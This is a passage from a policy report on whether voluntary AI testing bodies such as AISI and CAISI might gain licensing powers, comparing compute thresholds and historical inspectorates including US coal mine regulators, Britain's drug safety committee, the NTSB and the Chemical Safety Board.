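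The FDA needed some help from Congress. It raised the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. That process took five years, which is too slow for a computing threshold that would have lost almost all its meaning in that time at sixfold growth. By early 2025 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, so it had not yet tried its approach on the harder case.

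The Commerce Department acted faster with export controls on AI chips. Its October 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how quickly they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed a version for China that stayed just under the limit. A year later the department dropped that measure and adopted others that covered the new chip. It did so without a vote in Congress and against the interests of Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies.

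Whether a testing body's mandate can adapt this quickly depends on who controls its terms. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can change that figure as algorithms improve and designate models below it. The EU's threshold is also lower than California's, which alone gives it about fifteen more months before the threshold becomes outdated, assuming sixfold annual growth. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations will make it much easier to tell obsolescence from political drift, because anyone who wants to keep the old number will have a specific proposal to oppose.

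Legislators could instead write the adjustment into the law, as they do when they link benefits to inflation. A threshold that fell sixfold every year would reach 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations after two years. But nobody publishes an agreed index of algorithmic progress, and an error in the rate would compound each year. If legislators used MIRI's highest estimate, the threshold would fall in two years to about a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and would cover many harmless models.

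A different measure would not necessarily last longer. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a fixed limit would also lose its meaning if developers made more of their progress that way.

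AEI argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. Transparency duties do go out of date more slowly than technical standards, but a legislature still has to define whom they cover, and California uses the computing threshold to do that.

Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid most of these problems and could be the basis of a better rule. A law might cover any model that scores above a set level on hacking or biology tests, with AISI or CAISI revising the tests as they become too easy. Regulators would still need a rough measure such as computing power to decide which models to test. The June order already works partly this way, because the director of the National Security Agency can revise the classified threshold without asking Congress. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI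 Safety*, objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. If the director raised the threshold so that fewer models qualified, the public might never find out, whereas a threshold written into a statute can't be weakened in secret, although it does go out of date.

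## Inspection bodies that gained the power to stop work or sales

An outdated rule can become effective again if officials see the gap and persuade legislators to close it. Historians of nineteenth-century Britain found many inspectors who enforced a weak law, saw why it failed, and asked for stronger powers. If AI testers behaved the same way, testing could lead to licensing even though few groups outside government are asking for it. The main cases below all ended with officials gaining power, so they can show how this happens but not how often.

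### MacDonagh's theory of government growth

In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958), the historian Oliver MacDonagh drew mainly on his research into ships that carried emigrants from Britain and Ireland to North America. Captains packed passengers below deck, often with too little food, and many died of disease. MacDonagh described the government's response in five stages.

1. The public learns of an evil it finds intolerable, and Parliament passes a law against it, usually a weak compromise.
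2. The law has little effect, so the government appoints inspectors to enforce it.
3. The inspectors learn how people get round the law. They ask for amendments, and for a central office to direct their work.
4. Officials stop believing that one good law will solve the problem, and expect to keep revising the rules as they learn.
5. They ask for discretion to make detailed rules themselves, and use research to improve them.

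In MacDonagh's account nobody planned this growth. Each step seemed necessary to officials who were trying to do the job they already had.

The emigrant ships fit the theory fairly well. An 1828 law allowed three passengers for every four tons of a ship's capacity and left enforcement to customs officers. In 1833 the government sent its first emigration officer, Lieutenant Low, to Liverpool, and by 1837 there were ten officers in various ports. An 1835 law lowered the limit to three passengers for every five tons, so a 300-ton ship could carry 180 people instead of 225. In 1842 Parliament named the emigration officers to enforce the law and set out their powers. *Emigration and the State, 1803–1842* (Dunkley, 1980) disputes much of MacDonagh's theory but notes that the officers pushed their superiors to propose more sweeping measures than those superiors had intended.

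Critics rejected the idea that government grew by its own momentum. Parris (1960) replied that MacDonagh overlooked ideas that officials had absorbed without noticing, most importantly those of Jeremy Bentham, a philosopher who wanted expert inspectors to supervise public services. Jennifer Hart objected that MacDonagh and like-minded historians credited blind forces with reforms that Bentham's followers had planned. Gowan, in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, calls her attack "vitriolic".

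Dunkley gives more weight to outside interests. A. C. Buchanan, a merchant in the emigrant trade, proposed much of the 1828 law before he became an official. Canadians complained about sick and destitute arrivals, especially after cholera killed a tenth of Quebec's population in 1832. Liverpool's mayor asked for help because stranded emigrants were a burden on the city. Ministers were therefore already hearing similar demands from people with money and votes when the inspectors made their requests.

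Inspectors can also seek more power and fail to get it. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, points out that even Parris accepted that inspectors played a leading role in legislation. But when factory inspectors tried in the 1850s to make owners fence off dangerous machinery, the owners formed a national association to resist them, and in 1856 Parliament relaxed the requirement.

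Inspectors sometimes oppose expanding their own ranks. *Bureaucracy and Mental Illness* (Mellett, 1981) describes a board that began to license and inspect London's private asylums in 1828. For years the board wrote short reports and was satisfied with the owners. In 1842 two board members who sat in Parliament obtained wider powers of inspection. The board's national survey in 1844 exposed profiteering and found that 21 counties had no asylum. The survey helped to pass two laws in 1845, one of which created a national inspectorate. The new inspectors opposed any increase in their numbers because they thought a small board worked more harmoniously.

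New Zealand's dairy producers had good reason to welcome inspection, since careless farmers lowered the price of everyone's butter in London. The government appointed a travelling adviser in 1883 and passed its first dairy law in 1892. Rowe (1973), in *The Growth of Agricultural Administration, 1880-1900*, found that new laws in 1894 and 1898 closely followed the inspectors' requests, but concluded that MacDonagh's model as a whole did not fit.

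AISI and its American counterpart differ from all these inspectors because they have no law on AI models to enforce. An emigration officer who found an overcrowded ship had found a breach of the law, and if he could not punish it, the law had visibly failed. When an AI tester finds a serious flaw, the developer has usually broken no law. The EU AI Office is closer to MacDonagh's third stage, because it has a law to enforce and its staff can now discover how developers get round it.

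### American coal mines

Coal mining killed 3,242 people in the United States in 1907, the worst year on record. More than a tenth of them died in one explosion at Monongah, West Virginia. When Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, mine operators and the United Mine Workers, the main union, both wanted federal research into such explosions, but operators and many state officials did not want federal inspectors. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which now enforces federal mine safety law, the Bureau had to study accidents and help reduce them but had no authority to inspect mines.

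| Law | Disasters shortly before | What federal officials could newly do | Coal-mining deaths that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Monongah, 362 dead; Cherry, 259 | Do research and give advice | 2,821 |
| 1941 | Bartley, 91; Willow Grove, 72; Sonman, 63 | Enter mines and report what they found | 1,266 |
| 1947 | Centralia, 111 | Notify operators and states of violations, for one year | 1,158 |
| 1952 | West Frankfort, 119 | Order miners out of some dangerous mines | 548 |
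| 1969 | Farmington, 78 | Fine operators for every violation and close mines more easily | 203 |
| 1977 | Scotia, 26 | Apply one system to all mines, from the Labor Department | 139 |

Deaths fell partly because the industry employed fewer miners, about 133,000 in 1969 compared with 725,000 in 1910. The yearly death rate fell from about 3.9 to 1.5 per thousand miners over the same period.

For its first 31 years the Bureau relied on persuasion. It ran an experimental mine near Pittsburgh, trained rescue teams, and approved explosives and equipment that passed its tests. It showed that spreading crushed limestone over coal dust could stop an explosion from travelling through a mine, and in the 1920s it measured the dust in working mines to find how much limestone was needed. Congress used these results in the 1969 law, which required the mixed dust in most tunnels to be at least 65% incombustible.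 Like a computing threshold, that figure went out of date. It became too low as machines ground coal more finely, but MSHA raised it to 80% only in 2010, after an explosion killed 29 miners.

The Bureau needed more than disasters to gain a right of entry. Explosions killed 263 people at Dawson, New Mexico, in 1913 and 195 at Mather, Pennsylvania, in 1928, each far more than died at Farmington, yet Congress did not change the law. By 1941 the union had recovered from its collapse in the 1920s and the federal government had taken a larger role in working life. The union supported federal inspection, while many operators argued that state inspectors were enough.

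The 1941 law is the closest match in this history to an access-only mandate. According to MSHA, it let federal inspectors enter coal mines to obtain information but imposed no safety rules, so operators could ignore what the inspectors found. At Centralia, Illinois, federal inspectors reported dangerous coal dust several times before it exploded in 1947. The dead miners' families and the union could therefore show that officials had known about the danger but could not make the company remove it. Without the inspections, the explosion might have looked like an unforeseeable accident.

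The government briefly had the power to close mines in 1947 because it had seized them the year before to end a strike. After the explosion, it shut several hundred of them as unsafe. It lost this power when the owners got their mines back that summer. The Commerce Department's export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 were a similar improvisation. In the coal case, the improvised power did not quickly lead to a permanent one. Congress passed federal safety standards in August 1947, but provided no means of enforcing them and let them expire after a year.

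Federal inspectors also warned of hazards at West Frankfort, Illinois, before an explosion killed 119 miners there in December 1951. Seven months later Congress gave the Bureau its first lasting power to stop work, by letting inspectors order miners to leave if they found an imminent danger. But the 1952 law was aimed at disasters that killed five or more people, and most miners died one at a time or in small groups, often under a falling roof. It also exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers. President Truman signed it but complained that it was too weak.

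Ordinary miners did more than their union's leaders to help bring about the next major law. After the Farmington explosion in November 1968, the union's president, Tony Boyle, praised the mining company's safety record. A few months later, about 40,000 miners in West Virginia went on strike without the union's approval to demand compensation for black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Many operators, especially small ones, opposed the new federal standards as too expensive. President Johnson had sent Congress a stronger safety bill two months before Farmington, but reform had made little progress before the explosion.

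The Bureau later lost the powers it had gained. It had to help the industry produce more coal as well as make mining safer, and the Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* describes it as increasingly focused on production. In 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement to a separate agency. That agency then moved permanently to the Labor Department and became MSHA, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA's Main Celebrates Agency's Progress* (2016). The union supported the transfer and operators opposed it. The 1977 law also set up an independent commission to review most of MSHA's enforcement actions, according to MSHA's *1977* (2015). In 1995 Congress voted to close what remained of the Bureau, as ETHW's *U.S. Bureau of Mines* notes.

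Disasters best explain when Congress acted, since one came shortly before every law in the table. The union and, in 1969, the striking miners help explain why some disasters led to new powers while those at Dawson and Mather did not. The Bureau's expertise mattered more for the content of the laws than for their timing. Britain appointed mine inspectors in 1850 without decades of prior research, so inspection probably could have begun without the Bureau's research. The Bureau's inspections from 1941 mattered more politically, because they left a public record of warnings that companies had ignored. AI testing has so far produced very little public evidence of this kind.

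### British medicines

Before 1964, a British company could sell most new drugs without showing any independent body that they were safe. One was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Its British distributor withdrew it in December 1961. Social Audit, a campaign group, quotes the Labour politician Richard Crossman as saying that Parliament and the public "suddenly woke up" to the lack of controls.

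Ministers chose a voluntary drug safety scheme and started work on a law at the same time. In April 1963 the government told Parliament that a law on such a large subject would take time and that action on drug safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963). Two members of the expert group that had advised ministers dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. The resulting Committee on Safety of Drugs, under the Edinburgh physician Sir Derrick Dunlop, began reviewing new medicines in January 1964. Two years later, the Spectator's *Living with Drugs* described the scheme as an interim measure and the committee's members as unpaid practising physicians and other experts.

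The industry's main trade associations went well beyond access by promising that their members would not test a new drug on patients or market it against the committee's advice. This was de facto licensing, but it rested on an open agreement with known terms, unlike the pressure on American AI developers in 2026. No AI company has publicly promised to withhold a model whenever AISI or its American counterpart advises against release.

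Companies had practical reasons to keep the promise. The National Health Service paid for most prescriptions, and doctors would have been wary of a drug the committee had not cleared. In 1966 the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, told MPs that the industry was cooperating fully and that legislation would follow when Parliament had time (Hansard, 1966). Robinson was not the best witness, because he wanted to praise his own scheme, but there is no sign of a large company openly defying the committee. The agreement did not bind companies outside the trade associations.

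The committee handled far more products than any AI testing body. It received 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1972). These covered both sales and trials on patients. A small staff could manage so many because the committee judged evidence that the companies had collected, and could ask for more, but did not test the drugs itself. CAISI's technical staff could complete about 18 full evaluations a year, on the assumptions used earlier for its budget. A licensing authority for AI could handle more applications by copying the committee, but it would then rely on developers to test their own models honestly.

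The Medicines Act 1968 made approval compulsory, and licensing began in September 1971. Ministers became the licensing authority, and a new Committee on Safety of Medicines advised them. *Discussion on Control of New Drugs* (*Journal on Drug Safety Control*, 1971) described it as the successor to Dunlop's committee. Eric Scowen, the old committee's last chairman, led the new one. William Inman, the doctor who ran the system for reporting side effects, also stayed. Doctors still use that system's yellow cards, which the voluntary committee introduced in 1964.

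Under the Act, ministers could not refuse a licence on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy without first consulting the committee. By July 1972 they had followed its advice in every case where any appeal had finished, according to another answer in Hansard (1972). The experts could therefore continue much the same work while ministers took legal responsibility for the decision. A similar arrangement might suit AISI's staff, who could advise on releases without becoming the regulator.

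Monthly submissions fell from about 69 under the old committee in the first eight months of 1971 to about 37 under the new one in the last four, after licensing began. Companies may have hurried to submit products before the change, or the new procedure may have discouraged some of them, but four months is too short a period to tell. Products already on the market received licences automatically and waited years for a full review. This avoided a very long queue but left old medicines under weaker control than new ones.

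Thalidomide is the most likely reason that Parliament legislated, much as deaths from a poisonous medicine had led to a stronger American drug law in 1938. The government was already preparing a law before Dunlop's committee had reviewed any drugs, so the committee's success cannot have given ministers the idea. The voluntary scheme's success may even have made the law less urgent, but it also made the law easier to pass and carry out. Companies that already waited for approval had less to lose from compulsory licensing, which would also bind competitors that had not joined the scheme.

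Some people later wanted to return to a voluntary scheme like Dunlop's. Hartley and Maynard (1982) discussed replacing the statutory system with one in a study published by the Office of Health Economics, which the industry's trade association had founded. They were concerned about the costs of regulation, including delays to trials. The government relaxed the rules on trials but kept the licence. The old scheme's good record, which had provided a foundation for using legal powers, was also an argument for giving them up.

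### The Bureau of Corporations

Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903 at the request of President Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted to know how the largest American companies worked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls the Bureau its predecessor. The Bureau could demand documents and testimony, but it could not order a company to change anything, and the president decided which findings to publish.

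In 1904 James Garfield, the first commissioner of the Bureau of Corporations, recommended requiring large companies to hold a federal licence to trade across state lines. The bureau was an investigative body seeking more power in only its second year, as MacDonagh's theory would predict, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Bureau's right to information also unexpectedly obstructed a prosecution. In 1906 a federal judge ruled that leading meatpackers were immune because they had supplied information to the Bureau under a law that protected witnesses from prosecution. Congress narrowed the immunity a few months later. The House bill on CAISI would deliberately keep developers' information from regulators, though developers might then share more.

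The Bureau's investigation of Standard Oil was more successful and helped the Justice Department bring a case against the company. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke the company up but held that the law forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade. The ruling left many businesses unsure what they could legally do. According to the encyclopedia article *Federal Trade Commission Act (1914)*, businesses largely supported a commission because they hoped it would tell them in advance which practices were unfair. Competition policy was also a major issue in the 1912 presidential election.

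The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, could order a company to stop an unfair practice, although it needed the courts to enforce the order. It took over the Bureau's staff and unfinished investigations, and the Bureau's last head became the FTC's first chairman. The National Archives' *Records of the Federal Trade Commission* still includes the Bureau's papers. The Supreme Court's ruling and the election explain the timing of this change better than anything the Bureau did, and no disaster caused it. Business support made the change easier to pass. The Bureau contributed experienced staff and 11 years of records, which a new agency would have needed a long time to build up.

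### How long did it take?

| Body | First access to what it examined | First power to stop something | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines | 1941, by law | 1952, in limited cases | 11 |
| Committee on Safety of Drugs | 1964, by agreement | 1971, through ministers' licences | Nearly 8 |
| Bureau of Corporations | 1903, by law | 1914, through the FTC's orders | 11 |

The Bureau of Mines gained the power to stop work 42 years after its foundation. By the standards of these cases, it is too early to conclude anything from the inability of AISI and CAISI, both three years old, to block a release. But three cases are far too few for a forecast, and delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly. The dangers of a coal mine were much the same in 1952 as in 1941, while those of AI models released even two years apart can differ substantially.

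The wait was shortest for British medicines, where ministers had already committed to preparing a law when the voluntary scheme began. The dissenters and the Labour opposition could hold them to it, and later ministers could replace the scheme without admitting that it had failed. Britain's present government also promised binding rules for the most advanced AI models while AISI continued voluntary testing, but in December 2026 it rejected compulsory tests. In the United States, the House bill would only allow a study of a separate agency, and nobody would have to act on its findings.

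## Investigative bodies that stayed advisory

Coal mine inspectors and British drug reviewers eventually gained the power to stop what they inspected or reviewed. Legislators have also created investigative bodies that could only give advice, and kept them advisory for decades. Three American examples had very different outcomes from one another: a state railway board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and a small chemical safety board that the White House wants to close.

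### The Massachusetts railway board

Massachusetts created its Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1869, with three members and a clerk. The commissioners could inspect lines, collect accounts, question managers and investigate accidents. If they thought a railway charged too much or neglected its track, they could write to the company and, if it refused to act, report the refusal to the legislature. Thomas McCraw told the board's history in *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*, a chapter of *Prophets of Regulation* (1984).

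Charles Francis Adams Jr. dominated the board for its first ten years. According to American Heritage's *Men Who Made Rules*, he wrote in 1879 that the commissioners had "no power, except to recommend and report". He considered this a strength. He thought legislators knew too little about railways to set rates, and he expected companies to drop bad practices once experts had published the facts and the public had turned against them. Several midwestern states had instead passed laws that fixed maximum rates. In 1875 Adams took his argument to one of them, Wisconsin, where he spoke on whether "force bills or public opinion" would solve the railway question sooner, according to the speech's title in Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization*.

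The board's best-known success followed a collision at Revere, near Boston, that killed 29 people in August 1871. The railway had not used the telegraph to find out that one train was blocking another. The commissioners investigated, published their findings and persuaded the managers of the state's railways to discuss common safety rules. Over the next few years most lines fitted better brakes, although no law required it. But persuasion did not always help the weaker side. In 1877 the board published a report that helped defeat a strike by engine drivers.

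Adams had advantages that he tended to understate. When the legislature granted the railways their charters, it reserved the right to control them, so a company that ignored the commissioners risked a new law. No single company dominated the state, as some did elsewhere. The harm was also easy to see, since passengers knew what they paid and newspapers reported every crash.

Some historians doubt that such boards restrained the railways at all. *The Progressive Era*, published by the Mises Institute, a think tank hostile to regulation, argues that railways welcomed state commissions and tried to use them to form cartels. The Massachusetts companies had opposed earlier proposals for a commission, but they may well have come to like a mild one. Adams became president of the Union Pacific railway in 1884, according to the encyclopedia entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*, but this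 was five years after he left the board, so it is weak evidence of how he behaved as a commissioner.

Legislators strengthened the board's powers over rates and services in 1911 and turned it into the Public Service Commission in 1913, according to *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners* in the archive catalogue SNAC. The board had some binding powers before 1911, such as those over new railway shares and bonds, but for most of its life it relied mainly on advice. The 1911 law came 42 years after the board was founded, and the Bureau of Mines took just as long to get its first lasting power to stop work.

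This case may trouble supporters of AI licensing because Adams openly offered his board as an alternative to stronger laws, and its good record made those laws look less urgent. This happened without anyone capturing the board or underfunding it.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, inside the new Department of Transportation. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It then sends recommendations, mostly to the agencies that regulate each industry, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports a budget of $145 million and 416 employees in September 2025, and states that the agency has no authority to regulate or to start enforcement action. Its one judicial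 task is to hear appeals from pilots and mariners whose licences the regulators have suspended or revoked.

An early failure showed the danger of a regulator relying on a private agreement instead of an order. In June 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario and landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not require them and accepted the manufacturer's promise to improve the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

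Later that year, Congress passed a law removing the NTSB from the Transportation Department. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, legislators reasoned that no agency could investigate accidents unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other". The department regulates much of what the NTSB examines, so investigators inside it would have had to criticise their own superiors.

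The NTSB still uses this argument to explain why it should not become a regulator. In *The NTSB* (2017), an article in the airline pilots' journal InterPilot, the board points out that an agency that investigates accidents in its own industry often plays down its own mistakes. Many NTSB investigations produce more recommendations for the regulator than for anyone else. Recipients are free to refuse, and the article attributes the high compliance rate to the quality of the advice. The arrangement also suits the NTSB because the FAA takes most of the blame when a rule is too strict or too weak.

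At *Senate Hearing 109-1145* in the mid-2000s, a U.S. senator said that regulators and the industry had adopted more than 82% of about 12,000 NTSB recommendations. The aviation journalist Pimentel cited an FAA fact sheet that put agreement between the FAA and the NTSB at about 80%. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed 76 recommendations in 2025 and found the response acceptable for 67 of them, or 88%. That figure excludes the recommendations still awaiting a response, which numbered 1,143 in September 2025.

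Railways are an exception. Their federal regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The 80% and 6% figures are not strictly comparable, because an agency may take years to carry out a course of action it has agreed to, and the journalists may have counted only completed work. But different definitions alone can't easily explain so wide a gap.

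An overall percentage also gives equal weight to cheap and expensive changes. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer rewrote part of its maintenance manual, and the NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026. Automatic braking for trains, which the NTSB had been requesting since about 1970, was far more expensive. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

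The NTSB's head, Jennifer Homendy, has sometimes asked legislators to go beyond advice. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board made 50 recommendations a year later, and in July 2026 Homendy complained in a statement that important ones were still open (NTSB, 2026). She had already told a Senate hearing that she would support making them legal requirements, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). So an investigator can want its advice to be mandatory without wanting to enforce it. An AISI director could take the same position on a law requiring developers to fix serious flaws.

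Staff at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have strong rights to evidence. They can examine wreckage and flight recorders, and under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code they can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. But they depend on the companies involved in an accident for technical help. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports that some experts recommend closer ties with government laboratories and universities to reduce the risk of bias. AI testers who rely on a developer's engineers face much the same problem and have fewer legal rights.

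### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board does similar work for chemical plants on about a tenth of the NTSB's budget. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, after growing frustration that existing agencies were not investigating major chemical accidents properly (Insurance Journal, *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters*, 2026). It did not begin operating until 1998. The Pennsylvania news site TribLive reported in January 2026 that the board had just over 40 staff and that companies tend to follow its guidance although it has no enforcement power.

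Some of the board's troubles were internal. Its chairman resigned in 2015 after members of Congress from both parties accused him of mismanagement, and from 2020 to early 2022 only one of its five seats was filled. The 1990 law required it to make companies report accidents, but it issued the necessary rule only in 2020, after a court ordered it to. The board also needed an appeals court ruling to enforce its subpoenas against the drilling company Transocean, which had resisted them after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

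The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers safety at work, can turn the Chemical Safety Board's advice into rules. The Spokesman-Review reported that some of the board's recommendations have influenced the two regulators' rules, but others have not led to any. In 2006 the board asked OSHA for a general standard on explosive dust. In 2008 a sugar dust explosion at a Georgia refinery killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a standard the next year but never issued one. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards as Federal Recommendations* (2026), the board repeated a warning in November 2026 about equipment that lets workers shut off a leak from a distance. Its recommendations to both regulators on such equipment had been open for more than two years.

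The White House has used the Chemical Safety Board's lack of power as a reason to abolish it. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down* quotes the administration's complaint that the board "recommends policies that they have no authority to create or enforce". The administration also argues that the board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. By January 2026, the White House under President Trump had tried to eliminate the board in five budget requests, and Congress had refused every time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. A sixth attempt followed when the board had to request $0 in its *Budget Request FY 2027*.

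The chemical industry has helped to save the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates it. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board (*Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). Companies learn from the board's reports about accidents at other firms, and the board can't fine them for what it finds. This is good evidence that an industry will defend an investigator it has little reason to fear, but it doesn't show that the same companies would defend a regulator.

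The board's position in December 2026 is precarious but not hopeless. In May a House bill would have cut its funding from $14 million to $8 million for fiscal 2027, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. On 26 May a storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). Ten days later the House Appropriations Committee reported the bill with the full $14 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*). The deaths may have changed some minds, but Congress had reversed a similar House cut the year before without a disaster of that size. The board now depends on temporary funding that runs out on 11 December (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown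 looms*).

CAISSI, with a budget of about $10 million and allies in the industry, resembles the Chemical Safety Board more than it does the NTSB. But a president could close CAISSI more easily, because no statute establishes it. To close the board, a president would have to persuade Congress to stop funding it or repeal its statute.

### Does an advisory body need a regulator beside it?

One theory is that an advisory body remains stable and useful if a separate regulator can act on its findings, and otherwise becomes a substitute for regulation.

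| | Massachusetts board | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three commissioners and a clerk at first | 416 | Just over 40 |
| Allies | Newspapers, legislators | Congress, airlines, pilots, families of victims | Chemical companies, unions, Congress |
| Access to evidence | Inspections and company accounts | Wreckage, recorders, subpoenas | Site visits and subpoenas, sometimes after a court fight |
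| Separate regulator | None, but an active legislature | One for most kinds of transport | EPA and OSHA |
| Outcome | Mainly advisory for about four decades | Advisory and secure after 59 years | Advisory and under repeated threat |

The first half of the theory fits the NTSB's work in aviation well, but not its work on railways, where the regulator exists and has mostly not acted. Comparing the two industries is more informative than comparing separate organisations, because the NTSB has the same leadership and much the same reputation in both. The difference must lie largely with the regulator and the industry. Airlines have a commercial reason to accept costly advice because they lose passengers after a crash, while freight railways mostly lack that reason.

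The Chemical Safety Board is harder to explain with the theory. It works alongside two regulators, yet it is the least secure of the three, and the White House argues that those regulators make it unnecessary. A regulator in the same field can therefore make an investigative body both more useful and easier to abolish.

The Massachusetts case only partly supports the second half of the theory. The board delayed stronger regulation, but it also got results without a regulator because companies believed the legislature might act. In all three cases, the outcome seems to depend on whether somebody has the power to act on the advice and expects criticism for ignoring it. A separate agency can fill this role, but so can a determined legislature.

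Britain has no regulator that could act on AISI's findings about a model, and ministers have rejected compulsory tests, so developers have little reason to fear a new law soon. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can both investigate a model and enforce the rules, so after an accident it might have to judge its own earlier decisions. By the NTSB's reasoning, even a country that adopted licensing would benefit from keeping a separate body to investigate failures.

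All three American bodies also relied on publicity. Adams printed his findings, and the NTSB releases its factual reports before its members meet publicly to decide the cause of an accident. CAISI no longer publishes its reports on particular systems, so it lacks the main tool that made advice effective elsewhere.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate of success

The cases in this report do not show how often advisory bodies gain power, because they were chosen by their outcomes. The coal, medicines and corporations cases are well known partly because they ended in new powers, and the cases in this section illustrate bodies that went for decades without them.

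Suppose legislatures created 100 advisory bodies, of which 10 gained the power to block something, 30 survived as advisers, and 60 closed. Someone who studied three that gained power and three that stayed advisory would find that half gained power. The true share would be 10% of all the bodies, or 25% of those that survived. The closed bodies are the easiest to miss because they leave fewer records and fewer people to write their history.

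How a body is classified also depends on the date chosen. A historian writing in 1940 would have classed the Bureau of Mines as a body that stayed advisory, and the Chemical Safety Board could still close or gain powers. Choosing only cases that involve a new power can also make disasters seem to produce new powers reliably, though Longview has so far produced none.

Selected cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The NTSB's history shows that a respected investigator doesn't always gain a veto, and the Bureau of Mines shows that a body can gain one even if it starts out advisory. To estimate how often advisory bodies gain power, researchers would need to list every one that a government created in a given period, whatever became of it, and follow each for the same number of years. The estimate might still be imprecise. If five out of 20 such bodies gained power, the observed rate would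 be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%.

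## How power to block releases was added in the United States, and whether testing caused it

Researchers have to study a single case closely to learn whether testing caused an advisory body to gain power, because even a complete count of these bodies would not show this. The United States has had a voluntary testing body since 2023. Its government began to hold back AI models in June 2026, and by December members of Congress had written three bills that would make such a power permanent.

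### Four kinds of change

Mahoney and Thelen (2010) argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that how a rule changes depends on whether its defenders can block changes and how much freedom officials have to interpret or enforce it. The defenders' veto possibilities are strong if one defender is very powerful or if a proposal can fail at many points. The types of change they describe include layering, drift, conversion and displacement, in which new rules replace old ones.

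| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement | Conversion |

People who cannot remove a well-defended rule can often add something beside it. Conservatives in Europe, for example, failed to dismantle public pensions but added voluntary private ones. When a rule is vague and its defenders are weak, opponents don't need to replace it because they can use it for their own purposes.

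Hacker's table puts conversion where new laws are hard to pass and officials can easily reinterpret old ones. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their table from his but put drift in the same position, because they also count the power to stop a reinterpretation. In Washington, stopping a new law is much easier than stopping a reinterpretation. A bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September. But the Commerce Department can apply an export rule to a new product almost at once, and a company that objects usually has to challenge it afterwards.

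Mahoney and Thelen allow for this by noting that someone who can block changes to one institution may be unable to block changes to another. Their table, applied to each rule separately, predicts layering where AI policy needs a new statute and conversion where officials already have a flexible one. Events in 2026 mostly followed that pattern. However, the prediction would have been hard to make in advance, because nobody had measured how much discretion export law gave officials before they used it on AI models.

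One of their examples is close to what supporters of AI testing might hope for. In 1964 Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with deliberately weak powers. The commission's own staff did much to strengthen the law that created it by working with civil rights groups to bring cases to court. Judges read the law so broadly that it became one of the world's strongest rules against discrimination in hiring.

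### From April to December 2026

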